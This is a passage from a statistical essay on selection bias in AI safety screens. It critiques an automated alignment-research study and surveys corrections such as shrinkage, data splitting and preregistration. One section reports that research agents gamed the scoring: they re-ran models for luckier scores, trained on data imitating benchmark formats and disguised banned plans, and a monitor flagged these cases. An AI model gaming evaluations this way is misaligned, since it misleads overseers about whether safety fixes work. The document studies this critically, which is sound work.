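| Jailbreaks | 150 | 67 |
| Social bias | 169 | 60 |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57 |
| Power seeking | 125 | 41 |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | 39 |
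| Sycophancy | 216 | 26 |

### How far the winning scores are inflated

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 scores is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". This bias affects every score in the table, but they don't estimate its size. Suppose a model starts at 50% on three benchmarks of 200 items and reaches 80% on each. The share of the gap closed then has a standard error of about 3.3 points from the choice of test items. If 150 methods were equally good and had independent errors of this size, the best measured score would exceed the true score by roughly 9 points.

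The real inflation could be smaller, because the methods differ in quality and are scored on the same test items. It could also be larger, because each score comes from a single training run and the training seed adds noise. Luck on this scale can't make a useless method appear to close 82% of the gap, but it could account for a noticeable part of the 26% for sycophancy.

Luck affects the results of any screen most when the methods are similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, and the agents could copy and adjust each other's code.

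Chen and colleagues also show that the best score so far rises steadily during each search, but a best-so-far score can never fall. Averaged over the ten searches, it reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter. Pure noise around zero would produce nearly the same curve, since the expected best of 38 random scores is about 80% of the expected best of 150. The high scores rule out pure noise, but the shape of the curve is weak evidence of progress.

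An agent can overfit a benchmark to some extent without seeing the test examples, although the paper argues otherwise. The agents see scores on the same items throughout the search, and those scores carry some information about the items. The extra inflation is probably modest, because an agent can use that information only by choosing how to train a model on other data.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues also chose as the target the usable model with the most room to improve. This favours models whose starting scores are too low by chance, which would make every method in that search look better than it is. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

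*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look compelling while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues answered in the first version of their paper that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works in their study. A benchmark protects against persuasive but wrong arguments, though the winning method's score still misleads readers who don't know how many methods it beat.

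### Re-running a method for a luckier score

After each search, another monitor read the records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. Together they flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, the agent disguised a banned plan. Some cases fall into more than one group.

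Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the reported method. The one that reached the top three was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. The monitor may have missed some cases. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of them, because the model's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning. In Anthropic's earlier study of automated research, agents exploited the scoring in ways the researchers did not anticipate.

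The 26 re-runs added little to the inflation, because the searches contained about 1,600 scores. Ranking many similar methods and publishing the top score inflates the result in the same way, and the rules allow it. The re-runs could be useful, because each one measures an unchanged method again, and the differences between the first and second scores would give a direct estimate of the noise.

### Two uses of the held-out benchmark

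Each failure also has a held-out benchmark, which the agents never see and which doesn't affect the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues found that the top-ranked method for each of the ten failures did better than the untrained model on this benchmark. The winner's curse doesn't inflate this result, because the held-out scores weren't used in the ranking. If the methods had no real effect on the held-out benchmarks, the chance of all ten doing better would be about 1 in 1,000.

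Chen and colleagues then used the same benchmark to choose a method for further tests. They took the top three methods on each leaderboard and picked the one with the highest held-out score. Because that score is the best of three, it is slightly inflated. With 200 items and three equally good methods, the inflation would be at most about 3 points. The paper's plot of held-out scores labels the trained models only as "AAR-found" (AAR means automated alignment researcher), so readers can't be sure which bars show the top-ranked method and which show the chosen one.

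The chosen method then went through an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model talks to the tested model and tries to provoke the failure. A judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Chen and colleagues did not use the audit to choose among these methods, so its scores are free of the winner's curse. The chosen methods scored better than the untrained model for almost every failure at conversation lengths of one, three and five turns.

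### Evidence that the gains are real

The strongest evidence that the results were not due to a lucky training run comes from larger models. Chen and colleagues applied each chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, which required a new training run. For four of the ten failures, the larger model also came from a different family. The methods still improved the held-out scores, and audits of the larger models gave similar results to audits of the small ones. The held-out scores could still be slightly inflated because the same items had helped to choose the methods, but this does not affect the audits.

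The held-out benchmarks vary in how hard a test they are. Those for deception and jailbreaks come from different datasets than the benchmarks used for selection, while the one for power seeking consists of other games from one of the selection benchmarks.

In a side experiment on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 11.9% on a second and closed 2.0% on a third, so it had not fixed the failure in general. According to a figure in the paper's first version, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection. A narrow method can therefore pass that held-out test, and the audit is better evidence of whether a method fixes this failure.

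In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised one benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on tests they had not optimised was within 3 points of zero. New items from the same benchmark would probably still show a gain, so this isn't the winner's curse. The result supports the decision to require improvement on several benchmarks at once in the main searches.

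For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard, with 100 conversations each. The table gives their Petri scores.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In both cases the winner was clearly safer than the untrained model but about as safe as a method from the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop measuring anything useful beyond a certain score, that small models may have little room left to improve, or that progress continues too slowly for four methods to reveal it. Selection is another possible explanation, since part of the winner's lead over the mid-ranked method is luck. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

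The size of the gains also differs between the benchmarks and the audit. On deception, the winner closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but only about 28% of the distance from the untrained model's Petri score to the best possible score of 1. On prompt injection, it closed 79% of the benchmark gap and about 86% of the Petri distance. The winner's curse is too small to explain the difference for deception. The audit is probably a harder test of honesty than the benchmarks, because it uses new scenarios and scores only the worst behaviour in each conversation.

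### No new seeds for the winners

The paper and its appendices don't report retraining the ten winners with new seeds on the original models. The held-out benchmarks and audits therefore test the winners on new items but don't measure how much results vary between training runs. If a winner's seed happened to produce an unusually safe model, that model would do well on new items too. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to use that particular model, but a reader who trains a new one with the same method should expect a somewhat smaller effect.

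Chen and colleagues retrained the winner of the single-benchmark search on prompt injection, and its 70.9% comes from the retrained model. They don't give the winner's original search score, so the drop after retraining is unknown.

Retraining each of the ten winners with five new seeds would have taken about 25 hours on one processor, compared with about 800 hours for the 1,601 methods. Testing the retrained models on unused items from the same benchmarks would have measured the inflation directly.

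### What the capability gate let through

The gate uses 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions. It rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of these tests lies entirely below the untrained model's interval. Chen and colleagues calculate that a method will usually pass if it lowers a score by less than roughly 11 to 13 points. They describe the gate as ruling out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged.

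IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods. The drop was between 9.5 and 12.0 points on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. These methods passed the gate because it rejected a method only when the two intervals didn't overlap, which is much more lenient than testing the difference between the scores. With 200 prompts, an ordinary test would flag a drop of about 9 or 10 points, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison could detect smaller ones. The ten results aren't fully independent, because they share prompts and some of the untrained models, but a consistent fall of this size is very unlikely to be noise. The true drops may be slightly larger, because only methods within the limit were reported.

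The other abilities held up better. General knowledge scores were unchanged or higher for eight of the ten methods and maths scores for seven, although maths fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking method. The abstract's wording changed from "preserving general capability" in the first version to "largely preserving" in the current one. Anthropic's summary still describes the improvements as coming "without degrading capabilities", which the IFEval results contradict.

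### The comparison with human ideas

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea but could not revise it after seeing results. Chen and colleagues ran training for each idea with three seeds. On all seven failures, the best automated method scored higher than the best human idea.

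Luck helps the agents more than the humans in this comparison, because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scores, each from one training run, while the best human idea comes from at most seven, each with three runs. But most of the agents' leads are too large for luck to explain. On jailbreaks, their best method closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10%. The lead on sycophancy was smaller, 26% against 12%, so luck could account for more of it.

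Anthropic's summary highlights a wider lead on deception, where the agents closed 85% and the researchers 20%. The 85% is an average of the best method from each of several searches, and averaging doesn't remove the inflation that comes from picking the best. The 20% is the average of all six human ideas, the best of which closed about 68%. Comparing best with best reduces the lead from 65 points to about 17.

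The chance to iterate probably explains more of the lead than luck does. An agent could fix a problem and try again, while a human idea scored zero if it failed to improve one benchmark or failed the capability gate. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new searches from the human ideas, and these reached about the same scores as 30 searches without them. On deception, the best human idea and the best automated method shared a core mechanism. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and researchers. The results are better evidence that many attempts find good methods than that the agents have better ideas.

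### Searches that used the audit as the score

Three further searches selected winners by their Petri audit scores, so those winning scores are inflated by selection. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Only the 65% was chosen as the best of many scores, so the true difference is probably somewhat more than 7 percentage points.

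The other two searches used open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues report scores from a repeat audit for both. This removes the inflation due to noise in the first audit if they chose the winner before the repeat audit, but they don't say whether they did.

These searches also had a gate against refusing harmless requests, which caused most of the rejections. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method closed 48% of the gap but failed this gate, and the winner, the best method that passed, closed 22%. The gate compares the lower end of a method's interval for over-refusal, scored from 1 to 10, with a fixed limit. The smaller model's winner had a lower end equal to the limit of 1.024 to three decimal places, and the larger model's winner passed by 0.001. With a slightly different set of conversations, the gate could have rejected both.

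## Estimates that allow for selection

The winner of a screen probably has a score that is too high. The team can measure the winner again or correct the existing score. Correcting the score saves runs, but it relies on assumptions about the noise, the other variants or how the team chose the winner.

### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

With data splitting, the team picks the winner on one part of the data and estimates the winner's effect by averaging its scores on the other part. This requires only that the two parts are independent and that each measurement is unbiased, but both the choice and the estimate rest on less data. Suppose the team in the running example has run all 100 variants twice. If it chooses on the first run and estimates on the second, its winner is truly worth 5.4 points on average, and the estimate is unbiased with a standard error of 6 points. If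 it uses both runs for both steps, its winner is truly worth 6.3 points on average but scores 15.0.

Berman and colleagues give a formula for what the choice loses. For two variants whose true effects differ by g,

expected regret = g × Φ(−g / standard error of the difference).

Using only half of the data to choose multiplies that standard error by √2. With a gap of 4 points and ten runs per variant, the expected regret is about 0.3 points when the team uses all the runs to choose and 0.6 when it uses half.

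Cross-fitting recovers some precision. The team chooses a variant using the first half of the data and estimates its effect on the second half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. The team may pick a different variant each time, so the average describes a typical choice made with half of the data. In the example with two runs per variant, the cross-fitted estimate would average 5.4 points, compared with 6.3 points for the variant that the team would pick using all its data.

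Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used a data split to set the strength of steering vectors. They asked whether vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic or Judge, reduce sycophancy as well as a vector built for that purpose. In each of their 300 questions, a user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. Each seed divides the questions into a tuning half and a test half. For each vector, they tried eight strengths on five tuning halves, kept the strength that performed best most often, and used it unchanged on three test halves. On Gemma 2 27B, the Skeptic vector lowered the share of sycophantic answers by 9.6 points, and the purpose-built vector lowered it by 8.9.

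Only 85% to 88% of the questions in each test half were fully held out. The tuning and test halves never overlapped within a seed, but 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each test half also appeared in another seed's tuning half. Kelkar and colleagues have not measured the effect of this overlap. It is probably small, because if scores on the shared questions are inflated as much as scores on the tuning half overall, the overlap adds at most about a seventh of the tuning inflation to the test score. The three test halves also share questions, since each takes 150 from the same 300, so the close agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate tests.

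The split accounts for the choice of strength but not for later choices about what to report. Kelkar and colleagues tested 11 vectors per model and afterwards narrowed the main analysis to seven. They report that three critical roles achieved, on average, 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen 3 32B. They left out two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, partly because these worked in opposite directions on the two models. They also publish the omitted results, and including both roles would lower the averages to about 59% and 92%.

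### Pulling the winner towards the pool

Shrinkage needs no new data, because it uses the other variants to judge how much of the winner's lead is luck. Let μ be the pool's mean effect, T the variance of the true effects and E the error variance of the measurement m. Before the test, the best guess for any variant is μ, with variance T. The test adds a second guess, m, with variance E. If both distributions are normal, the best combination weights each guess by the inverse of its variance:

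estimate = (μ/T + m/E) / (1/T + 1/E) = μ + h² × (m − μ), where h² = T/(T + E).

This is the posterior mean, the average true effect among variants with that measurement. For the winner in the running example, it is 2 + 0.2 × (18.8 − 2), or 5.4 points, which matches the winner's average true effect. The posterior variance is T × E/(T + E), or 7.2, so a 95% interval runs from about 0 to 11 points.

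The formula has no term for the number of variants. Once the team knows the winner's own measurement, learning that it beat the others adds no information about its true effect, because winning depends only on the measurements. The same applies to screens with several stages. In the earlier two-stage screen, the winner's four runs averaged 11.9 points. Four runs have a reliability of 0.5, so the shrunken estimate is 7.0 points, again the true value. But the team has to include every run. Shrinking only the three stage-two runs towards the mean of the whole pool would give 5.9 points, which is too low because the survivors were already better than the pool.

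Shrinkage can also change which variant the team chooses when some variants have more runs than others. A variant that scores 12 points in one run has an estimated effect of 4.0 points. One that averages 9 points over four runs has an estimated effect of 5.5 points, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

Shrinkage makes the estimates right on average across the pool but biased for particular variants. A variant truly worth 8 points would get an average estimate of only 3.2 after one run. A team with an exceptional variant will therefore underrate it until the team collects more data.

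### When the assumed spread is wrong

The team also has to know the spread of the true effects. In the running example, the team would report 10.4 points for the winner if it assumed a standard deviation of 6 points instead of 3, and 3.0 points if it assumed 1.5.

A team can estimate T by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the measured effects, here 45 − 36 = 9. But the 45 is an estimate too, and with 100 variants it has a standard error of about 6.4. The estimate of T could easily be 3 or 15 instead, which would put the winner at 3.3 or 6.9 points. In about 7% of screens, the estimate of T would be zero or negative, and the formula would give every variant the same effect. With four variants this would happen about half the time, which is why Berman and colleagues warn against relying on the estimated spread when there are few treatments.

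Running every variant twice, with different test items each time, gives a direct estimate of h², since the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability. In the version of the running example where item luck contributes 16 of the 36 units of error variance, two runs with different seeds on the same items would correlate at 0.56 instead of 0.2. The team would then shrink the winner's score only to about 11.4 points, because it would mistake luck with the items for a real difference between variants.

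The normal formula can also fail when the spread is right but the distribution has heavy tails, with a few variants far better or worse than the rest. Suppose 99% of variants are worth 1.7 points and 1% are worth about 32. This pool has the same mean and standard deviation as the running example. A variant that measures 32 points is almost certainly one of the rare good ones, yet the formula estimates its worth at 8. A variant that measures 18.8 is probably ordinary, and the formula gives 5.4 points when the best estimate is 3.3. Berman and colleagues note the first error, a downward bias when one treatment is far ahead.

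Some steering results look like this, such as the best layer in Hundia and colleagues' study. The team can settle such a case with just three new runs, which would easily distinguish 8 points from 32.

### Unbiased estimates that keep the first stage

An average over the last stage's runs is unbiased, but it discards the winner's earlier results. Robertson and colleagues describe a general way to recover some of that information. Their method replaces the last-stage average with its expected value, given the pooled results and the fact that this treatment won. The new estimate is still unbiased, and its variance is never larger than that of the last-stage average.

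Cohen and Sackrowitz derived such an estimate in 1989 for trials that pick the best treatment after the first stage, and Bowden and Glimm extended it in 2008 to stages of different sizes. Masihuddin and Misra (2022), in *Estimation of the Selected Treatment Mean in Two Stage Drop-the-Losers Design*, give the formula for two treatments. Let each treatment have n₁ runs in the first stage and the winner n₂ more, with an error of standard deviation σ per run. If M is the winner's pooled average and L is the loser's first-stage average, the formula simplifies to

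estimate = M − (n₁/n₂) × s × φ(w)/Φ(w),

where s = σ√(n₂/(n₁(n₁ + n₂))) and w = (M − L)/s.

The winner's first-stage average must have been above L. If M is far above L, the winner needed little luck to be selected, and the formula subtracts almost nothing. It subtracts more if M is close to L or below it, because luck probably raised the winner's first-stage average. Suppose two finalists have five runs each, the winner gets five more, and its pooled average M is 10 points. With an error of 6 points per run, the estimate is 9.9 if the loser's average L was 6, and 8.8 if L was 9.5.

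With more than two variants, L is the best first-stage score among those dropped. Suppose the team in the running example gives three more runs to the best of its 100 variants. In a typical screen, the best two first-stage scores are 18.8 and 16.4, and the new runs average 5.4. The pooled average is 8.7, and the formula lowers it to 5.4, the same as the average of the new runs alone. The first run contributes almost nothing to the estimate, because any variant that won against 99 others would have had a very high first score.

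The formula assumes that errors are normally distributed with a known size and that the team fixed the selection rule in advance. Robertson and colleagues point out that such estimates don't work for trials that make arbitrary changes partway through. A team that drops a leading variant on a hunch would have to use only the fresh runs.

Removing the bias also reduces accuracy. Although the pooled average is too high on average, Masihuddin and Misra prove that with two treatments its mean squared error is exactly σ²/(n₁ + n₂), the same as without selection. They also prove that another estimator never has a higher mean squared error than the conditionally unbiased one, and has a lower one for some true effects. The result for the pooled average is specific to two treatments.

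### Intervals after a close race

In *Inference on Winners* (2024), Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey apply the same idea to a single stage. They treat the winner's measurement as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. Their conditional interval contains every true effect for which the observed measurement would not be surprisingly high or low among draws from this distribution. Their point estimate is the true effect for which such a draw would be equally likely to fall above or below the observed measurement.

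These intervals can be extremely wide. The table shows the 95% interval for a winner that measures 18.8 points in one run with an error of 6. The ordinary interval would be 7 to 31.

| Runner-up's score | Conditional interval |
|---|---|
| 6.8 | 5 to 31 |
| 16.4 | −37 to 29 |
| 18.5 | about −420 to 22 |

When the winner is far ahead, conditioning on its win over the runner-up removes little information, and the interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. When the lead is small, the runner-up's score acts like the threshold in a significance test, and even a very poor variant that happened to win would typically score just above it. The lower end of the interval therefore falls without limit as the lead shrinks to zero.

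Andrews and colleagues' hybrid interval prevents this. It starts with a wide interval that covers the true effects of all the variants at once with very high probability, and considers only true effects inside it. In the running example, if that wide interval has a 0.5% chance of missing at least one of the 100 effects, it extends about 24 points either side of the measurement, so the hybrid interval can't go below about −5.5, however narrowly the winner beat the runner-up. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid more stable than resampling methods but often wider than necessary.

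The shrinkage interval of 0 to 11 points is much narrower because, unlike the conditional and hybrid intervals, it uses the observation that most variants have modest effects.

### Repeated splitting with SIREN

The result of a single split depends on which items happen to fall in each half. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a method called SIREN that averages over many splits. It starts after a search over prompts or programs has finished. The team freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of test items that the search did not use. SIREN divides the pool at random into two halves, ten times in the main experiments. Each time, it scores all the candidates on one half and turns the scores into weights:

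weight of candidate k = exp(s_k/τ) / sum of exp(s/τ) over all candidates,

where s_k is the candidate's score and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. It then uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half. The final estimate is the mean over the ten splits.

To compute error bars, SIREN calculates how much each test item contributes to the estimate, including its influence on the weights, and repeatedly reweights the items at random. This takes no new model runs and doesn't repeat the search. In simulations with 50 equally good candidates and 500 test items, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 49% of the time. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate contained it 94% to 95% of the time.

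SIREN estimates the performance of a selection rule, not of one winner. The rule picks a candidate at random from the shortlist, giving better-scoring candidates a higher chance. In the main experiments, scores ranged from 0 to 1 and the temperature was 1, which made the chances almost equal. If one of ten prompts scored 35% and the other nine scored 25%, the best one would have a 10.9% chance of being picked. SIREN's estimate is then close to the average performance of the shortlist.

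The experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They covered 176 combinations of subject, model, search method and budget, with 11 open models, two search methods and four budgets. The highest score differed from the soft rule's performance by 1.85 points on average, and SIREN's estimate differed by 0.24. This comparison is of little use to a team that deploys the best prompt, because part of the 1.85 points may be that prompt's real advantage over the shortlist's average.

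When the paper compares each method with its own target, the highest score is off by 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24. Each also agrees with its target in 165 of 176 cases on whether tuning beats the default prompt. This check doesn't show that the winner's curse was negligible, because it treats the observed scores as the truth and draws new samples of items from them, so it can't detect luck in the original set of items.

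Two smaller experiments with one model used separate law questions to test the prompt that the search returned. That prompt scored 0.35 and 0.80 points higher than the soft rule, so the soft rule somewhat understated its performance, although neither difference is precise. A lower temperature would bring the rule closer to picking the top scorer, but would make the intervals less reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In one set of simulations, intervals for a rule that always picked the top scorer contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for the soft rule.

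SIREN is better suited to comparing search procedures than to predicting how one safety intervention will perform. It also treats the shortlist as fixed, so a team would have to rerun the whole search on new development items to find out how it would perform if repeated.

### Which correction suits which goal

Berman and colleagues simulated two treatments with 20 to 100 participants in total and compared the main corrections, as well as the bootstrap. The bootstrap resamples the data many times, picks a winner in each resample, and measures how far that winner's score exceeds the same treatment's score in the original data. It then subtracts the average excess, which estimates the inflation, from the original winner's score.

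The table gives their recommendations. Gaps are in standard deviations of a single participant's outcome, and "uncorrected" means choosing a treatment and estimating its effect from all the data. The second column is about the selected treatment's effect, and the third is about the effect of the treatment that is truly best.

| Gap | Least bias, selected | Least bias, best | Interval, selected | Least regret |
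|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Data splitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Hybrid | Uncorrected |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected | Uncorrected | Uncorrected | Uncorrected |

If each run in the running example counts as a participant, a gap of 0.8 is a difference of 4.8 points between two variants with 10 to 50 runs each. Choosing between variants that far apart is easy, and correcting the winner's estimate for selection mostly adds noise. For nearly tied treatments, the advice on mean squared error is less clear, because the paper recommends shrinkage in its summary table but the bootstrap in its conclusion.

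A second simulation was modeled on a commercial website-testing platform, with 5,700 visitors and two to ten variants, 82% of which had no true effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few variants, but shrinkage and the bootstrap did about as well as the number of variants grew. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error with few variants, and the bootstrap had the lowest with more. Selecting the winner using all the data always had the least regret, so a team can select that way and still report a corrected estimate.

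None of these simulations had more than ten treatments, so they are weak evidence about a first-stage screen with 100 variants. The bootstrap does poorly in such a screen because it treats the measured differences between variants as real. In the running example, it would use a variance of 45 for the true effects instead of 9, and would estimate the inflation at about 10.0 points instead of 13.5. The corrected score would be 8.8 points, still 3.4 too high. Shrinkage does better in that setting if the spread of true effects is well estimated, and enough fresh runs of the winner do better still.

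### A flawed judge on both halves

Splitting removes the error that comes from chance differences between the halves. It doesn't remove an error that is the same in both. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study this problem for decisions such as which city to send a refugee to. Researchers often can't observe what would have happened under a different decision, so they fit a model to past data and use its predictions to choose and evaluate new decisions. Even if they fit separate models on separate data,

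expected estimate = true value + average error of the evaluating model on the chosen decisions.

The last term is zero if the model's estimates are right on average for every decision. If its estimates are consistently too high for certain decisions, those decisions are more likely to be chosen, and a second model of the same kind will overestimate them too.

Their simplest example can be adapted to steering. Suppose a vector's benefit rises steadily with its strength, reaches 20 points at 99% of the maximum strength, and then drops to zero at the maximum. A team with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 1.2 points across all strengths. But it predicts the greatest benefit, 19.9 points, at maximum strength, where the true benefit is zero. If the team split the data in half and fitted a line to each half, both lines would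 have the same problem.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a refugee programme in which no assignment could improve employment over random assignment. The usual model-based evaluation produced estimated gains of about 60%, similar to the gains of 22% to 75% in published studies of real programmes. In a sample of 55 *Management Science* papers that used data to improve decisions, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

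Bastani and colleagues say that splitting still works when researchers compare the average measured outcomes of a limited number of treatments, as a safety screen does. The problem returns if the team uses a judge model's verdicts to estimate actual harm, because the judge's consistent mistakes affect both halves of the data.

More runs can even increase the amount by which a judge's favouritism inflates the winner's score. Suppose 4 of the 36 units of error variance in the running example come from the judge favouring particular variants. After one run per variant, this favouritism adds about 1.5 points to the winner's score, and those points remain in any retest with the same judge. With unlimited runs, the other errors disappear and the team picks a much better variant, worth 8.3 points instead of 5.4. But the favouritism now has more influence on which variant wins, and it adds 2.8 points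 to the winner's score.

Bastani and colleagues recommend estimates that combine a model's predictions with real outcomes. A safety team could do something similar by having people label a random sample of the final test answers. The team would take the judge's average over all the answers and add the average difference between the human and judge labels in the sample. If the human labels are right, a poor judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the human and judge labels disagree on a tenth of 200 sampled answers, the correction has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The team would need a labelled sample from both the winner and the untreated model, since the judge's errors may differ between them.

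## Preregistering a staged screen

Most corrections for selection depend on facts about the search. Shrinkage needs the scores of all the variants, a Bonferroni correction needs their number, and a conditionally unbiased estimate needs a selection rule that the team fixed in advance. Readers usually have to take the team's word for these facts, but preregistration lets them check against a dated record. To preregister, researchers write down their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect the data, and deposit them in a time-stamped registry such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted.

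For a registered report, peer reviewers also assess the plan before the experiments begin, and the journal provisionally commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Gundersen (2021) points out in *The Case Against Registered Reports* that nobody reviews an ordinary preregistration. It also doesn't commit anyone to publishing the results.

Researchers use preregistration to separate confirmatory work, which tests a claim they stated in advance, from exploratory work, which looks for claims worth testing. In a staged screen, the early stages are exploratory, and only a final test of the winner on fresh data can confirm that it works.

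### Choices that readers can't see

Small undisclosed choices can change a conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit that disclosed it was not preregistered, reports that one Holm-adjusted p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs, although its data had not changed, because adding another model changed the random numbers used to calculate it. The final analysis fixed this by using a separate seed and more random draws for each comparison.

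Choosing the main outcome after seeing the results can bring back the winner's curse, even on fresh data. Suppose a team measures its winner on four safety scores, each with a standard error of 1.2 points. If the true effect is the same on all four and the errors are independent, reporting the highest score as the main result overstates the effect by about 1.2 points on average. Registering one primary measure prevents this. Registering the list of variants also stops a team from testing 100 and reporting that it tested ten.

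*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists choices that researchers are free to make when studying how AI agents behave. They can switch model versions after seeing early results, reword the prompt, adjust the temperature or allow one condition more tokens. Later, they can choose whether to retry, exclude or count a refusal, and which models to report. The rule for refusals matters particularly in safety work, because if it also counts unreadable answers as safe, a steering vector that breaks the model would score well.

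Vaccaro's template has fields for the exact model version, the sampling settings, the full text of every prompt, the judge's version and instructions, and the rule for excluding answers. Researchers also disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts before registering one is legitimate, but readers need to know about the other 14. For staged studies, researchers can register decision rules, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

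To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The results ranged from a reverse effect to one well above the range typical of people. Some of this spread reflects real differences between models and questions, and the test doesn't show how often researchers exploit such variation. But a researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

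### A registration for the running example

Preregistering a staged screen requires some fields that an ordinary experiment doesn't need, especially rules for promoting and dropping variants. The plan below uses the earlier budget of 300 runs, with 100 for a first look, 150 for the ten finalists and up to 50 for the winner. Each run includes a new measurement of the untreated model.

| Field | Registered plan |
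|---|---|
| Variants | A numbered list of 100, with all settings; no additions after stage one begins |
| Primary measure | Fall in the harmful-response rate, in points, with a named judge and fixed prompts for it |
| Stage one | One run each; the ten highest scorers that pass the early gate advance |
| Early gate | Drop a variant if its measured capability loss exceeds 5 points |
| Stage two | 15 more runs each, on new prompts; the highest average over all 16 runs wins |
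| Final stage | The winner only, on prompts that nobody has used in the search |
| Final sample size | Set by the formula below, up to 50 runs |
| Stopping rule | Finish all the final runs before anyone sees a score |
| Final gate | One-sided 95% limit on capability loss below 2 points, on a larger test |
| Claim | The variant is useful if the 95% interval for its effect lies entirely above 4 points |
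| Dropped variants | Publish every score, number of runs, shrunken estimate and reason for dropping |
| Deviations | Log the date, the reason, who had seen which scores, and the result under the original rule |

The early gate is lenient because the first capability test is noisy. With an error of 2 points, the gate would wrongly drop a harmless variant less than 1% of the time. The final gate is strict and uses a longer test, but only one variant has to take it.

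The team can't know the final sample size in advance, so it registers a formula. For a 90% chance of showing an effect above 4 points,

final runs = ((1.96 + 1.28) × 6 / (shrunken effect − 4))².

In a typical screen, the winner's 16 runs average 9.5 points. An average of 16 runs has a reliability of 0.8, so the shrunken effect is 2 + 0.8 × 7.5, or 8.0 points, and the formula gives 24 runs. Using the unshrunken 9.5 points would give only 13 runs and lower the chance of success from the intended 90% to about 67%. The shrunken effect is itself uncertain by about 1.3 points, so the average chance of success with 24 runs is closer to 80%.

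The plan must also cover awkward cases. If the shrunken effect is 4 points or less, the team stops and reports that no variant qualified. If the formula gives more than 50 runs, the team uses all 50 and reports the lower power. The team doesn't know the pool's mean and spread beforehand, so it registers how it will estimate them from the first stage, with a fallback in case the estimated spread is zero.

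Preregistration does not remove the selection bias from the screening data. If the team had registered the winner's stage-two average as its main result and followed the plan perfectly, it would typically publish 9.2 points for a variant worth 8.0. If it had registered the average of all 40 runs, it would typically publish 8.6. Only the average of the 24 final runs is unbiased, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

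*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of training models to reply in the user's variety of English, has a useful deviation log. The log records that the study used 287 requests instead of 300 and dropped one planned labelling step. The researchers also calculated their intervals without a grouping they had registered, then redid the calculation with it. The new intervals were 0.93 to 1.02 times as wide as the originals, and all ten main contrasts stayed above zero.

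A preregistration can allow for some deviations in advance. The registration for the last study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) allowed one change of graphics card and driver before the replication runs began, and any later change would have stopped the study. The researchers used this allowance.

### Keeping the final data closed

A plan to use fresh data works only if nobody looks at the data early. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, enforced this in code for two of three studies of neural networks trained on simulated fluid flow. The program that loaded the test data would open it only if the evaluation script was running and the registration was already in the version history, unmodified. Modgil also recorded a digital fingerprint of every trained model beforehand, so nobody could swap in a better one.

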